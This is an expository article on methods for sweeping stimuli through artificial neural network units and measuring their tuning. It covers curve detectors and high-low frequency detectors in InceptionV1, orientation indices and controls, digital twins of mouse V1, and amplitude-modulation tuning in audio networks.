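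There is little reason to limit the number of stimuli when testing artificial units. Mohan and colleagues used 36 orientations, 5° apart, with four phases and five spatial frequencies, for a total of 720 pictures. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* used 16 orientations, 16 phases and eight frequencies, for a total of 2,048 pictures. Its orientations are 11.25° apart, which is close enough for the unit described above. But if a unit were as narrowly tuned as the sharpest cell in the cat study, which had a half-width of 3.8°, its largest measured response could be as little as 22% of its true peak.

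The width of the stimulus matters too. *Beyond topography* (2025) tested networks with a wedge that rotated through 36 positions around the centre of the image. The wedge was 10° wide, so each position began where the last one ended. Smaller steps would have given a smoother curve, but the wedge's width would still have blurred any tuning much narrower than 10°.

When the width is unknown, the experimenter can repeat the sweep with every angle shifted by half a step. If the new points don't fall close to the line through the old ones, the step is too large.

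### Choosing what to record

The sum before ReLU can show suppression that is lost in the activation, as in the phase sweep of the simple unit. In one curve-detecting unit of InceptionV1, the sum averages about −200 over natural images and the unit is active in only 11% of cases, so most of an orientation sweep would be exactly zero after ReLU. It is best to record the sum and mark zero on the plot, because only values above zero reach the next layer.

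Experimenters need to be careful when combining outputs that can be negative. Mohan and colleagues combine the responses at four phases by taking their root mean square. This is a sensible way to ignore phase, but it treats a response of −1 the same as a response of +1, so a suppressed unit can look like an excited one.

A convolutional channel or a sparse autoencoder feature also has a value at every position in the image. Pospisil and colleagues recorded only the unit at the centre, which keeps the position of the stimulus under control. Mohan and colleagues averaged over all patches. Averaging suits stripes that cover much of the image, but if a feature is active in only one of 196 patches, its average is 1/196 of its value in that patch.

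*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) took the maximum instead. For its curve features, it drew curves in every patch, recorded the highest activation over all patches and kept the highest value among all images with the same angle. This finds a response wherever it occurs but discards its location. The same paper describes a first-layer feature for L-shaped corners that responds when the corner is aligned with the patch grid but not when it is split between patches. With a maximum over positions, the feature would appear to detect corners anywhere, because some copy of the corner would always be well placed. To reveal the dependence on position, one has to move a single corner across the image one pixel at a time and plot the activation at each position. The activation should rise and fall once per patch.

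Raw activations have no common scale, so researchers often express them in standard deviations of the unit's activation over natural images:

z = (a − mean) / standard deviation

Drawn curves produced activations in InceptionV1 as high as 24 standard deviations above the average. That is a very strong response, but measuring in standard deviations exaggerates the responses of units that are rarely active. For example, a unit with an activation of 10 in a tenth of natural images and 0 in the rest has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, so an activation of 10 is 3 standard deviations above its mean. If another unit has an activation of 10 in only one image in a hundred and 0 in the rest, the same activation is almost 10 standard deviations above its mean. It is safer to also report the unit's highest activation for a photograph.

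Dividing each curve by its own maximum has the opposite problem: it makes negligible responses look large. In AlexNet, 13% of units gave zero for every V4 shape, and another 7% responded to just one shape at one rotation. After division by the maximum, that single response would look like perfect selectivity. Pospisil and colleagues screened out such units by kurtosis, a statistic that grows when a few values lie far from the rest. They kept units with a kurtosis between 2.9 and 42, the range they found in V4 cells. A unit that responds to only one of their 362 shapes has a kurtosis of about 360.

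### Running the controls

An untrained network has the same layers as the trained one but random weights, so it shows how much apparent tuning comes from the architecture and the stimuli alone. Mohan and colleagues compared the vision transformer OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 with such a network at each stage of training. Training increased the number of orientation-selective units in the early and middle layers, but the deep layers lost selectivity. Without the comparison, researchers might have attributed the selective units that remained in the deep layers to training.

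Untrained networks still have settings that can affect the result. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) compared networks with brain scans rather than measuring tuning curves. In one version of its analysis, an untrained network matched V1 better than a trained one by 0.030, but the difference was −0.002 after the analysis removed a component tied to the mean response profile. A methods section should therefore state how the untrained network normalizes its activations and how the analysis treats the mean.

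The second control shuffles the responses among the stimuli. It guards against selectivity indices that come out high by accident. A traditional index for orientation is

(R_pref − R_orth) / (R_pref + R_orth)

where R_pref is the response at the preferred orientation and R_orth is the response 90° away. Responses of 3 and 1 give 0.5, while 103 and 101 give 0.01, although the difference is the same. In a noisy cell, choosing the highest response as "preferred" also pushes the index up. Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser (2014), in *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*, judged such indices poorly suited to measuring tuning. In a commentary on that work, Tzvetanov (2016) stresses their demonstration that even untuned cells can score highly.

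Mohan and colleagues use an index based on the whole curve:

OSI = |Σ r(θ) e^(2iθ)| / Σ r(θ)

The index represents each response as an arrow whose length is the size of the response and whose direction is twice the orientation. It equals the length of the arrows' sum divided by their total length. A flat curve above zero gives 0, and a response at a single orientation gives 1. They compute the index at five spatial frequencies and keep the highest value, which would inflate the score of an untuned unit. To account for this, they scramble the orientation labels at each frequency, recompute the five indices and again keep the highest. A unit counts as selective if fewer than 5% of these shuffles give a value at least as high as its own. Even so, among the 2,048 features they examine in each layer, about 100 would pass by chance if none were tuned.

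Passing a shuffle test is limited evidence that an artificial unit is tuned. Because the unit has no noise, almost any smooth curve scores higher than a scrambled copy of itself, including one that follows a gradual change in image energy. The index also subtracts the lowest response first, so a unit that varies between 100 and 100.001 can score as highly as one that varies between 0 and 1. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* requires a range of only 0.000001, which it describes as loose. The untrained network and the energy plot protect better against these cases. In AlexNet, Pospisil and colleagues found that trained units fitted the curvature model far better than either untrained units or shuffled responses.

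Finally, the experimenter varies a second property to see whether the first result holds, as *High-Low Frequency Detectors* did by changing the frequency ratio along with the angle. This matters for gratings because orientation tuning can depend on spatial frequency, as in the mouse study. Imagine a unit that prefers horizontal stripes when they are wide and vertical stripes when they are narrow. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* averages its orientation curves over spatial frequency, which could make this unit look untuned. Mohan and colleagues select the frequency with the highest index, which would make it look sharply tuned to one orientation. A heatmap of orientation against frequency would show two bright patches. If the preferred orientation shifted gradually with frequency, the heatmap would show a slanted ridge, and an orientation curve measured at one frequency would be a slice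 through it.

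## Sweeping orientation and curvature in curve detectors

Layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 has ten units that respond to curves. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes them as responding to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. The same six researchers then studied the units in detail with rotated photographs and drawn curves, which took months instead of the week they had expected.

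"Curve Detectors" studies curves partly because of a dispute about what deeper units detect. Most researchers accepted that units in the first layer detect edges, but many doubted that deeper units detect anything with a simple name, such as ears or cars. Curve detectors fall between edge detectors and detectors for objects or their parts. Curves are also easy to draw, and layer 3b is close enough to the input to trace each unit's connections back to the pixels.

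A curve's orientation here is the direction in which it bulges. Stripes look the same after a 180° rotation, but a curve bulges the opposite way, so a sweep of curves has to cover 360° rather than 180°.

### Rotating photographs

The researchers rotated photographs that activate one curve detector and recorded the activation of every unit in the family at each angle. They call the result a *joint tuning curve*. Each unit's activation is roughly Gaussian around its preferred orientation, and as one unit's activation falls, the next unit's rises.

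This handover is more informative than any single peak in activation because it suggests that the units respond to rotated versions of the same thing. A unit that responded to the numerals on a clock would also lose activation as the clock turned, since numerals have a right way up. But we would have no reason to expect a different unit to become active at the angle predicted from its own optimized image.

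The experiment provides little evidence about which curves the units miss, because it used only photographs that had already activated a curve detector. If some texture prevents a unit from responding to a curve, photographs with that texture were never tested.

### A heatmap of drawn curves

To control the radius, the researchers drew their own curves and varied orientation and curvature together. They plotted each unit's activation as a heatmap, with orientation on one axis and curvature on the other. The strongest responses, 24 standard deviations above the average for dataset images, came from arcs that resemble the unit's optimized image in orientation and curvature.

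The active region on the heatmap is a triangle, wide for tight curves and narrowing towards straight lines. An oval would be expected if the activation fell off separately on either side of the best orientation and the best curvature. The researchers explain the triangle by the number of orientations an arc contains, which increases as the arc tightens, from none in a straight line to every orientation a curve can have in a full circle.

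A simplified calculation shows how this produces a triangle. An arc of length L and radius r bends through an angle of

β = L / r

in radians, or about 57.3° × L/r. If the arc bulges towards θ at its midpoint, it bulges towards θ − β/2 at one end and θ + β/2 at the other, and every direction in between occurs somewhere along it. Suppose a unit is active whenever some stretch of the arc comes within τ of its preferred direction μ. The unit is then active for

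|θ − μ| ≤ β/2 + τ

With arcs 60 pixels long and a tolerance τ of 10°, an arc with a radius of 30 pixels bends through 115°, and the unit is active up to 67° on either side of its preferred direction. This limit falls to 39° at a radius of 60 pixels and 17° at 240 pixels. Half the arc's bend, β/2, is proportional to the curvature, 1/r, so the region where the unit is active has straight sides when curvature is on the vertical axis.

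The tuning width of such a unit depends on the arcs used to measure it. Orientation sweeps with a radius of 30 pixels would give a tuning curve almost four times as wide as sweeps with a radius of 240 pixels. A half-width for a curve detector therefore means little without the radius and length of the arcs.

### Angles as a rival explanation

The triangle alone does not show that a unit detects curves. The rule above requires only a short stretch of outline at the right tilt, so an edge detector could satisfy it too. The researchers also worried that their units might respond to many shapes with the right orientation, because the units tolerate a wide range of radii and respond partially even to straight edges, which are curves of infinite radius. They could not test every possible shape, so they tested one plausible alternative, an angle made of two straight arms.

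On the heatmap for angles, the activations form two distinct lines. Each line marks the orientations at which one arm of the angle is tangent to the preferred curve. The activations are strongest where the lines touch, which is where the angle looks most like that curve.

The simplified rule gives the same pattern. The two arms of an angle face θ − β/2 and θ + β/2, like the two ends of an arc, but no part of the angle faces the directions in between. With a preferred direction of 0° and a tolerance of 10°, the unit is active over these ranges:

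| Bend β | Arc | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 20° | −20° to 20° | −20° to 20° |
| 60° | −40° to 40° | −40° to −20°, and 20° to 40° |
| 120° | −70° to 70° | −70° to −50°, and 50° to 70° |

An angle produces only the two sides of the triangle, and an arc fills in the middle.

The researchers also drew a series of shapes that gradually change from an angle into a curve. As the corner became rounder, the space between the two lines filled in, as the rule predicts. The strongest activation also increased with each step, which the rule does not predict. An edge detector should respond about as well to one arm of an angle as to a stretch of an arc, and best to a straight edge. The increase is therefore better evidence for curve detection than the triangle is.

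A longer line is unlikely to explain the increase, because rounding off a corner shortens the line if the ends stay in place. A quarter-circle is 21% shorter than the two arms of the right angle it replaces.

The weights support the same reading. Olah and colleagues found that a curve detector in 3b receives strong positive weights from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, arranged in the shape of the curve. The detector adds up matches along the whole curve, so an angle that matches along one arm supplies only part of the total.

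The heatmap for angles also contains a weaker second pattern, where one arm of the angle lines up with the tangent but the angle faces the wrong way. Curve detectors might also respond to spirals and ellipses, which contain arcs, but a series from angles to curves does not test this. *Zoom In* accepts that a curve detector may occasionally respond to some other kind of stimulus, but argues that any such stimulus must be rare or cause weaker activations.

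### Streaks, fill and colour

Thin streaks run through the triangles on the heatmaps. Two arcs on opposite sides of a streak differ so slightly in orientation or curvature that a person would barely notice, yet the unit's activation differs by several standard deviations. The researchers conclude that curve detectors are fragile. They found the same problem in striped filters in the network's second convolutional layer, so the curve detectors may inherit it.

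Some streaks could come from how the arcs fall on the pixel grid. One could check by redrawing the heatmap with every arc moved by half a pixel, which should change the streaks that come from the grid and leave those that depend on orientation or curvature in place. The sensitivity is real in either case, but streaks from the grid would be weaker evidence of how the unit responds to smooth edges in photographs.

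The streaks make it harder to test invariance. The researchers had inferred from photographs that curve detectors are largely invariant to colour, brightness and texture. They then varied the colour of drawn curves and whether the shapes were filled, and report that the results confirm this invariance. But suppose a black arc produces an activation of 21 standard deviations and a red one produces 18. If turning the black arc by a fraction of a degree can also lower the activation by 3 standard deviations, this pair of images does not show whether colour matters.

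Averaging over a small block of the heatmap makes a consistent difference between colours easier to detect. If the activations of 25 neighbouring arcs scatter independently by 3 standard deviations, their average has a standard error of 0.6. The difference between the averages for two colours then has a standard error of about 0.85, so a consistent drop of 3 would stand out. Streaks run across several neighbouring arcs, so the block has to be wide enough to include many streaks.

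The sweep supports invariance only on average. The streaks disprove invariance in the strict sense that no tiny change to a curve matters, even though the sweep varied only orientation and curvature. The researchers expect that someone free to change every pixel could find much worse cases.

The evidence supports only the claim that a unit keeps its preferred orientation when the colours change. The size of its response may still depend on colour. The optimized images have opposite hues on the two sides of the curve, and Olah and colleagues report that the units respond more strongly to such a difference. A curved boundary between two colours should therefore activate a unit more than a thin line with the same colour on both sides. The tests with filled shapes show that the units respond to the edge of a solid area as well as to a line.

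"Tolerance" describes a curve detector's response to changes in radius better than "invariance" does. The unit keeps its preferred orientation over a wide range of radii, but it responds to a narrower range of orientations as the radius grows, and it responds only partially to a straight edge.

The effect of texture is harder to judge. The photographs in the rotation experiment show curves with many textures, but the researchers chose them because they already activated these units. A stronger test would show the same arc in several textures at constant contrast, including textures that seldom appear in the activating photographs.

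Plain arcs also lack the short lines at right angles to the curve that appear in the optimized images. These lines slightly increase activation, a preference the researchers call *combing*. They suggest that it may come from wheel spokes and the markings on clock rims, from a role in detecting fur, or from a shortcut in how the network builds curve detectors. None of these explanations has clear support. A sweep over the number and length of the lines would at least measure how much they affect activation.

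### The curve family across four layers

Heatmaps take up a lot of space, so the researchers introduced the *radial tuning curve* to compare whole families. It plots orientation as the angle around a circle and activation as the distance from the centre, so a unit with one preferred orientation appears as a single petal.

The area of a petal can be misleading because it grows with the square of the activation. If a unit's second response is 30% as strong as its main one and covers an equally wide range of angles, the second petal has only 9% the area of the first and is easy to overlook.

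This matters because curve units in earlier layers also respond weakly to curves 180° away from their preferred orientation. The researchers call these responses *echoes*. InceptionV1 has curve units in four consecutive layers, starting with conv2d2, which has two kinds. One kind prefers several nested curves with the same orientation and increasing radii, and the other responds to a line with smaller lines sticking out of it. Units in this layer have echoes, and so do the ordinary curve detectors in the next layer, 3a, but the curve detectors in 3b do not.

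Line detectors are a likely source of the echoes. A line looks the same after half a turn, so a unit that relies on line detectors should respond somewhat to a reversed curve, whose middle section has the same tilt. The weights also suggest how 3b removes the echoes. Early curve detectors that face the opposite way inhibit a 3b unit at every point along its curve, so a reversed curve lowers the unit's total input even if some of its edges line up with that curve.

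The radial tuning curve for 3b has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom, which weakens the claim that the ten units together span every orientation. *Double curve detectors*, which respond to curves in two orientations, help fill the gaps. However, a double detector's activation does not show which of the two orientations is present, so the network would need other units to tell them apart. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, later found sparse autoencoder features that fill several gaps. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, treat the units and features as fragments of a single curve manifold, a continuous set of activations along which orientation varies.

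The gaps also limit how well the family fits the definition of equivariance. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, write the definition as

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

For the curve family, f(x) is the list of ten activations for an image x. On the left side of the equation, g rotates the image by 36°. On the right, g moves each activation to the next unit. The two sides would be equal if the ten units differed only in orientation and were evenly spaced 36° apart. With uneven spacing, the two sides are only approximately equal, and a rotation can move a curve from a well-covered orientation into a gap.

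A sweep of arcs can mislead, as it does with unit 406 in the fourth layer, 4a. The unit responds to upward-facing curves, but also to curves at two other angles, which is hard to explain if it is a curve detector. The photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans from an angle. The researchers decided it is better to think of the unit as a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions.

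A circular rim viewed at an angle appears as an ellipse, and part of an ellipse looks like an arc. Sweeping only arcs could reveal that unit 406 was odd, but not what was missing. A useful next step would be to sweep complete ellipses of varying flatness. If the unit detects tilted rims, it should respond more to a moderately flattened ellipse than to a circle or an isolated arc.

The researchers say that whether to call such a unit a shape detector or an object detector can be a matter of judgement, particularly in 4a, where the network starts to represent three-dimensional geometry. The sweep narrows the choice, but in this case the photographs settled it.

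### Comparing a hand-written network

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, used the same sweep to test their explanation of how the network detects curves. They built artificial curve detectors by setting the weights by hand, then presented the drawn curves to both these and the learned detectors. The two sets of detectors responded in approximately the same way across a range of radii and orientations.

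*An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes a small Python program that filled in the hand-written network's weights for hundreds of units over five layers. Striped filters feed into simple line detectors, which feed into better line detectors and early curve detectors, and these combine into the final curve detectors. At each stage, a unit receives positive weights from simpler detectors that lie along the tangent of its preferred shape.

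Rohin Shah writes in his Alignment Newsletter summary that the network has around 50,000 parameters. Most of them repeat a pattern at a new angle, and Shah estimates that this symmetry reduces the amount one has to understand by a factor of about fifty. A program can therefore set thousands of weights from a few rules, such as that curves facing the opposite way should inhibit a unit.

According to Shah, one of the researchers chose the weights without looking at those in the original network. This makes the agreement between the hand-written and learned units more informative, because it did not come from copying the weights. If the explanation had left out something essential, the sweep might well have revealed it. For instance, without inhibition from opposite curves, echoes would probably appear 180° from the peaks. The test was not blind, though, since the team already knew how the learned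 units responded.

The agreement shows that the rules are sufficient to produce roughly the right responses to plain curves, but InceptionV1 may follow different rules, because different calculations can give the same results on a limited set of images. Even an edge detector can produce a triangle, as the comparison with angles showed, so both the triangle's outline and the activations inside it have to match.

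The hand-written units show this limit, since Shah notes that they handle colours and textures less well than the original units do. Someone who compared the two networks only on plain curves could think they were equivalent, even though the hand-written one is much less general. The explanation is incomplete for colour and texture, exactly the properties to which the learned units are supposed to be invariant.

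A more demanding test is to put the hand-written units into the original network and see whether it still works. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, reports that the researchers did this and mostly recovered the original performance. This is stronger evidence that the copy captures something useful, because photographs contain colours and textures that plain curves lack. Still, the network can perform well without every activation matching, and the rest of it may compensate for errors in a few units.

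Direct evidence that the learned network uses similar steps has to come from its own weights. *Zoom In* reports that one can read a curve-detection algorithm from them, with no sign of a second major cause of activation. It also reports many smaller weights whose role the researchers do not understand. These could help the original network handle colour and texture, contribute to the streaks, or have little effect.

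### Curve features in a vision transformer

Newer image models often process images quite differently from InceptionV1. In 2025, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* looked for curve detectors in a vision transformer. It used sparse autoencoder features instead of individual units, and measured radial tuning curves for curve features selected by manual inspection.

In the transformer's second layer, each of these curve features responds at a specific angle, and together they cover the full range. This is good evidence that curve features exist outside convolutional networks. The researchers selected the features by hand, so the result does not show what share of the layer's features detect curves.

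The study kept only the highest activation at each angle, which could exaggerate the width of the tuning because the drawn curves also varied in curvature. Under the simplified rule from earlier, a drawn curve that bends through 20° activates a unit up to 20° from its preferred direction, while one that bends through 120° activates it up to 70° away. Taking the maximum over both would always show the wider range. Wide petals could then hide gaps between features, so plotting a separate radial curve for each curvature would be useful.

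The curves also differ in scale from those in InceptionV1. The transformer's patches are 16 pixels across, and an arc with the 60-pixel radius that the InceptionV1 units prefer would bend only about 15° while crossing one, bowing out by half a pixel at its middle. Curves must be much tighter to be clearly visible within a patch, so the experiment reproduces the orientation tuning but does not test whether the transformer detects the same curves.

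When a curve is repeated in every patch, a feature's activation in one patch may depend on the copies around it, because the patches exchange information. Showing a single curve on a blank background would test whether the feature needs this repetition.

The study also traced how the transformer builds a feature that detects the upper half of a curve. Colour-contrast features in the earliest layer contribute to a line detector, line detectors contribute to a curve detector, and lines and curves together activate the upper-half feature. InceptionV1 has a similar sequence, despite its very different architecture. The researchers estimated these connections from gradients, which approximate how much one feature affects another, so the evidence is less direct than evidence from a convolutional network's weights.

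The study's corner feature misses corners that are split between patches, which suggests that the two networks may handle position differently. The sweep could not show whether the curve features have the same weakness, because it drew each curve within a single patch. In a convolutional layer, neighbouring receptive fields usually overlap, so a curve that falls partly outside one unit's field may lie entirely within the next unit's. The transformer's patches do not overlap, so a small shift can split a curve between two patches before the first layer processes it.

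## Sweeping gratings, spatial frequency and sound

The sweeps of drawn curves varied mainly orientation and radius. The standard grating experiment varies orientation, spatial frequency, phase and contrast over a grid, and stores one activation for each combination. To get a tuning curve for one property, the experimenter can average the activations across all values of each other property, or take a slice at a single value.

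### From a grid to a curve

*Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* is a good example of current practice. It tests digital twins of mouse V1, which are networks trained to predict the activity of recorded neurons from what the mouse was seeing. The networks use eight different visual encoders, each with 108 output units. The study presents its 2,048 full-contrast gratings to each encoder, then reduces each unit's responses to four curves, the last of which uses extra gratings at lower contrasts:

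| Curve | Orientation | Spatial frequency | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | varied | averaged | averaged |
| Spatial frequency | preferred | varied | averaged |
| Phase | preferred | preferred | varied |
| Contrast | preferred | preferred | averaged |

The orientation curve comes first and supplies the preferred orientation for the other three. If averaging picks out the wrong orientation, the other curves will describe the unit's responses to stripes that may barely activate it.

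This can happen because the encoder's outputs can be negative, and the study averages them with their signs. Suppose a unit gives these responses at one spatial frequency:

| Phase | Stripes at 45° | Stripes at 135° |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 11 | 5 |
| 90° | 1 | 3 |
| 180° | −9 | 1 |
| 270° | 1 | 3 |

At the preferred phase, 0°, the unit's response is 11 to stripes at 45° and 5 to stripes at 135°. Averaging over phase gives 1 and 3 instead, which changes the preferred orientation from 45° to 135°. The responses at 45° are larger, but the positive and negative ones mostly cancel in the average. In a unit that only computes a weighted sum of pixels, they would cancel completely at every orientation, and the averaged curve would be flat however sharply the unit was tuned.

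The error then carries over to the phase curve. The study measures phase sensitivity as F1/F0, the size of the response's once-per-cycle oscillation divided by the size of its mean. This ratio is 10 for the stripes at 45° and 0.67 for those at 135°. A researcher who relied on the signed average would report 0.67 and conclude that the unit is much less sensitive to phase than it is.

There is still a case for keeping the signs. If later layers simply add up the unit's output over many gratings of unknown phase, they can use only the signed average. That average is a reasonable measure of what a simple readout could learn from the unit, but a poor measure of which gratings change the unit's output most.

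In *TAVAE*, Meszéna, Murray and colleagues (2026) average absolute values instead. For the unit above, this gives 5.5 at 45° and 3 at 135°, which agrees with the slice. Strong suppression then counts as a strong response, as it does with Mohan and colleagues' root mean square.

Slices can also mislead. Suppose the stripes repeat every 10 pixels and turn about the middle of the picture, and the unit's receptive field lies 30 pixels from the middle, along a stripe. Turning the grating by 9.6° moves the stripes at the receptive field by 5 pixels, which swaps light and dark there. A slice at one fixed phase would show a steep drop within 10° even if the unit were broadly tuned. Taking the best phase separately at each orientation avoids this.

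### Scoring orientation selectivity

*Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* scores each orientation curve with the arrow-based index that Mohan and colleagues use, after subtracting the lowest response:

gOSI = |Σ r(θ) e^(2iθ)| / Σ r(θ), where r(θ) = R(θ) − min R

For example, a unit might have responses of 3, 7, 3 and 1 at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. Subtracting the lowest response leaves 2, 6, 2 and 0. These are the lengths of four arrows, each drawn at twice its original angle, so they point at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. The two arrows of length 2 cancel, leaving an arrow of length 6 at 90°. Half of that angle, 45°, is the preferred orientation. The index is 6 divided by the total length of 10, or 0.6.

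Without the subtraction it would be 6/14, or 0.43, because a constant cancels only in the numerator. The traditional index, which compares only the preferred orientation with the one at right angles to it, gives 6/8, or 0.75. A published selectivity score is therefore hard to interpret without its formula.

The study reports an index of about 0.30 for most of its models, which it describes as moderate and broadly compatible with mouse V1. That is lower than "moderate" suggests, because after the subtraction even a very broad, cosine-shaped hump scores 0.5, and narrower humps score more. A typical unit in these models must therefore have a curve of another shape, perhaps with two humps, or with a wide plateau and one dip.

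Dips are a particular problem for signed units. Reversing the sign of the example unit gives −3, −7, −3 and −1, which become 4, 0, 4 and 6 after the subtraction, and the index falls from 0.6 to 0.43. Yet reversing the signs of both a unit and its outgoing weights would leave the network's predictions unchanged, so part of the score reflects an arbitrary choice of sign.

The index is a poor measure of how much information the units carry about orientation. The researchers trained linear classifiers to read a grating's orientation from the encoder's output. Across the models, the classifiers' accuracy was only weakly related to the average index (r = 0.31, p = 0.053).

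The alternative to an index is to fit a curve. Because orientation is circular, the usual choice is a von Mises function, the circular relative of the Gaussian:

f(θ) = b + A · exp(κ(cos 2(θ − μ) − 1))

The curve peaks at μ, at a height of A above b, and κ sets its width. The half-width at half-height is 24.6° for a κ of 2 and 12° for a κ of 8.

Meszéna and colleagues used such fits on a variational autoencoder, a network that encodes an image as a list of numbers (latent variables) from which it can rebuild the image. They trained it on 40 × 40-pixel patches of natural images and treated each of its 1,799 latent variables as a model neuron. Their gratings had 36 orientations and 50 phases but only one spatial frequency, six cycles across the patch. They fitted each orientation curve with both a von Mises function and a constant, and classed a model neuron as selective if the R² of the von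 Mises fit was at least 0.5 higher than that of the constant. By this test, 1,415 model neurons (79%) were selective.

R² is the share of the variation in a curve that a fit accounts for. The best constant fit is the mean, which accounts for none of it, so a unit passes the test if a single hump accounts for at least half. Because the test depends on the curve's shape, a unit whose response barely changes can pass if the change is smooth, and a unit with two equally sharp humps can fail. Some of the other 384 units might also pass with wider or narrower stripes.

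The height of these curves can also change without any retraining of the encoder. To study how learning a task changes V1, Meszéna and colleagues gave the model an expectation that gratings would be at 45° or 135°. This lowered the curves of units with preferred orientations near, but not at, those angles.

Testing at a single spatial frequency is a limitation if orientation tuning depends on frequency. *Orientation Tuning Depends on Spatial Frequency in Mouse Visual Cortex* attributes this dependence to receptive fields whose light and dark regions are arranged asymmetrically. This explanation isn't specific to living cells, so artificial units with asymmetric kernels should show the same dependence.

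### High-low frequency detectors

A grating has the same spatial frequency everywhere, so it is a poor test for units that respond to a change in frequency. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen such units in layer 3a of InceptionV1, just before the main curve detectors. The researchers rotated the line between a fine pattern and a coarse one, and varied the ratio of their frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of angles, and together the fifteen covered all 360°. The full circle is necessary because half a turn puts the fine pattern on the opposite side.

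The researchers then looked at how the network builds these detectors. Most of the strong weights from an earlier layer, conv2d2, come from two clusters of units, one for fine textures and one for coarse. Both clusters feed every detector. Where one cluster excites a detector, the other inhibits it, and only the spatial arrangement differs between detectors.

To check that the clusters were real, they applied non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of weights with a few recurring patterns. It produced two factors, each a weighted combination of conv2d2 units. The five largest weights range from 0.55 to 0.93 in the high-frequency factor and from 0.34 to 0.44 in the low-frequency factor, so neither factor depends on a single unit. The images optimized for the high- and low-frequency factors show fine and coarse textures, respectively.

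The researchers could not establish from those images that the factors respond to fine and coarse patterns in general, so they ran a separate sweep of single-frequency patterns, varying the frequency and rotation. Rotation had little effect on either factor's response. When the researchers averaged over rotation, the high-frequency factor responded to high frequencies and the low-frequency factor to low ones. This average is easier to trust than the one in the digital twins because the researchers first plotted the responses against both frequency and rotation, and could see that averaging would lose little information.

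The crossed-cosine texture in this sweep is, as the researchers acknowledge, not exactly the same at every rotation, so any variation in response that repeats every 90° of rotation could come from the stimulus.

The two factors also explain why the frequency ratio is a sensible property to vary. Let d(f) be the high-frequency factor's response to frequency f minus the low-frequency factor's response. If the weights on the two sides are equal and opposite, which the researchers found to be nearly true, a detector's input is

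d(f₁) − d(f₂)

where f₁ and f₂ are the frequencies on its two sides. A uniform texture gives zero whatever its frequency. If d also rises in proportion to the logarithm of frequency, the input depends only on the ratio f₁/f₂. That can hold only over a limited range, since d has to level off somewhere. Keeping the ratio at 4, say, while raising both frequencies would show where.

The high-frequency factor also responds slightly to bright green and magenta, which may be why the optimized images have those colours on the high-frequency side. InceptionV1 routes the connections between these layers through a small number of channels, which may have made the two factors unusually clean. But the researchers found similar factors in networks without this bottleneck. They also found similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all about 30% of the way through the network.

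In the next layer, the detectors mainly help to find object boundaries. One boundary detector, unit 345 in layer 3b, is strongly excited by detectors for a frequency change across a vertical line, whichever side has the higher frequency. Its tuning curve for these stimuli should therefore have two peaks, 180° apart.

### Two-part receptive fields in mouse V1

In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) found something similar in living cells. They showed mice 5,100 photographs, trained a network to predict the responses of V1 neurons, and used it to synthesize 20 images for each neuron. The images had to differ from each other as much as possible while keeping the predicted response to at least 85% of its maximum. When the mice saw these images, the neurons responded 75% as strongly as they did to their single best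 image.

For many neurons, almost any crop from a particular texture worked in one part of the receptive field, while the other part required a fixed pattern. Ding and colleagues tested this description by building new images from it. These images drove the neurons at 86% of the level of the original 20, compared with 31% for images that used a texture across the whole receptive field.

The texture part usually preferred higher spatial frequencies than the fixed part, so the researchers suspected that the neurons respond to boundaries between fine and coarse regions. To test this, they took bird outlines from photographs and filled the bird and the background with gratings. For 99.1% of 1,200 model neurons, the image that produced the strongest response contained a boundary. The two sides differed only in spatial frequency for 39.2% of the neurons, only in orientation for 21.6%, and in both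 for 38.3%. Most simulated simple and complex cells responded most strongly to a single uniform grating, so the choice of images alone doesn't explain the result.

An ordinary grating sweep would have missed the best stimulus for nearly all of these neurons. However, Ding and colleagues ran the bird-outline test only on the model. The model's predicted responses to natural image patches also correlated only weakly with spatial frequency (median correlations were 0.09 for the texture part and −0.14 for the fixed part), so frequency evidently plays a small part in determining the response to an ordinary picture.

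Ding and colleagues write that the two-part structure of the mouse neurons "closely parallels" InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors and may be a shared way of finding boundaries. The parallel is good for frequency but less certain for invariance. The mouse neurons tolerate shifts on one side and require a fixed pattern on the other, whereas both sides of an InceptionV1 detector draw on the same two general texture factors. Sliding the pattern on each side separately would show whether the artificial units have the same asymmetry.

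### Sweeps in networks trained on sound

The auditory counterpart of a grating is a sound whose loudness rises and falls regularly. The number of cycles per second, called the amplitude-modulation rate, matters for recognizing speech and many everyday sounds. In *Cascaded Tuning to Amplitude Modulation for Natural Sound Recognition*, Koumura, Terashima and Furukawa (2019) varied this rate in sounds they fed to a network of 13 layers with 128 units each. They had trained the network to sort 0.19-second clips of animal and environmental sounds into 18 categories, which it did with 45.1% accuracy, compared with about 6% for guessing. The network received raw waveforms, without the separation into frequencies that the inner ear performs.

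The stimulus was eight seconds of white noise with modulated loudness, and the researchers averaged the results over 16 samples of noise. They measured two curves for each unit. One was the unit's average activation at each modulation rate. The other was its synchrony, meaning how closely the activation follows the modulation:

synchrony = |Σ a(t) e^(2πi·m·t)| / Σ a(t)

Here a(t) is the activation at time t in seconds and m is the modulation rate. The formula is the orientation index with the position in the modulation cycle in place of the doubled angle, and it has the same weakness. The network's activations can fall to −1, so the researchers added 1 to all of them. A unit that varies by 0.1 around zero varies between 0.9 and 1.1 after this shift, so its synchrony is only 0.05 even if it follows the modulation perfectly.

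Every tuning curve in the first two layers was flat. Some units had tuned synchrony from the third layer onward, and a few had tuned average activation from the fifth. In higher layers, many more units had tuned average activation, and the modulation rates that units followed best were slower. Recordings from animals show the same two trends from the auditory nerve to the cortex.

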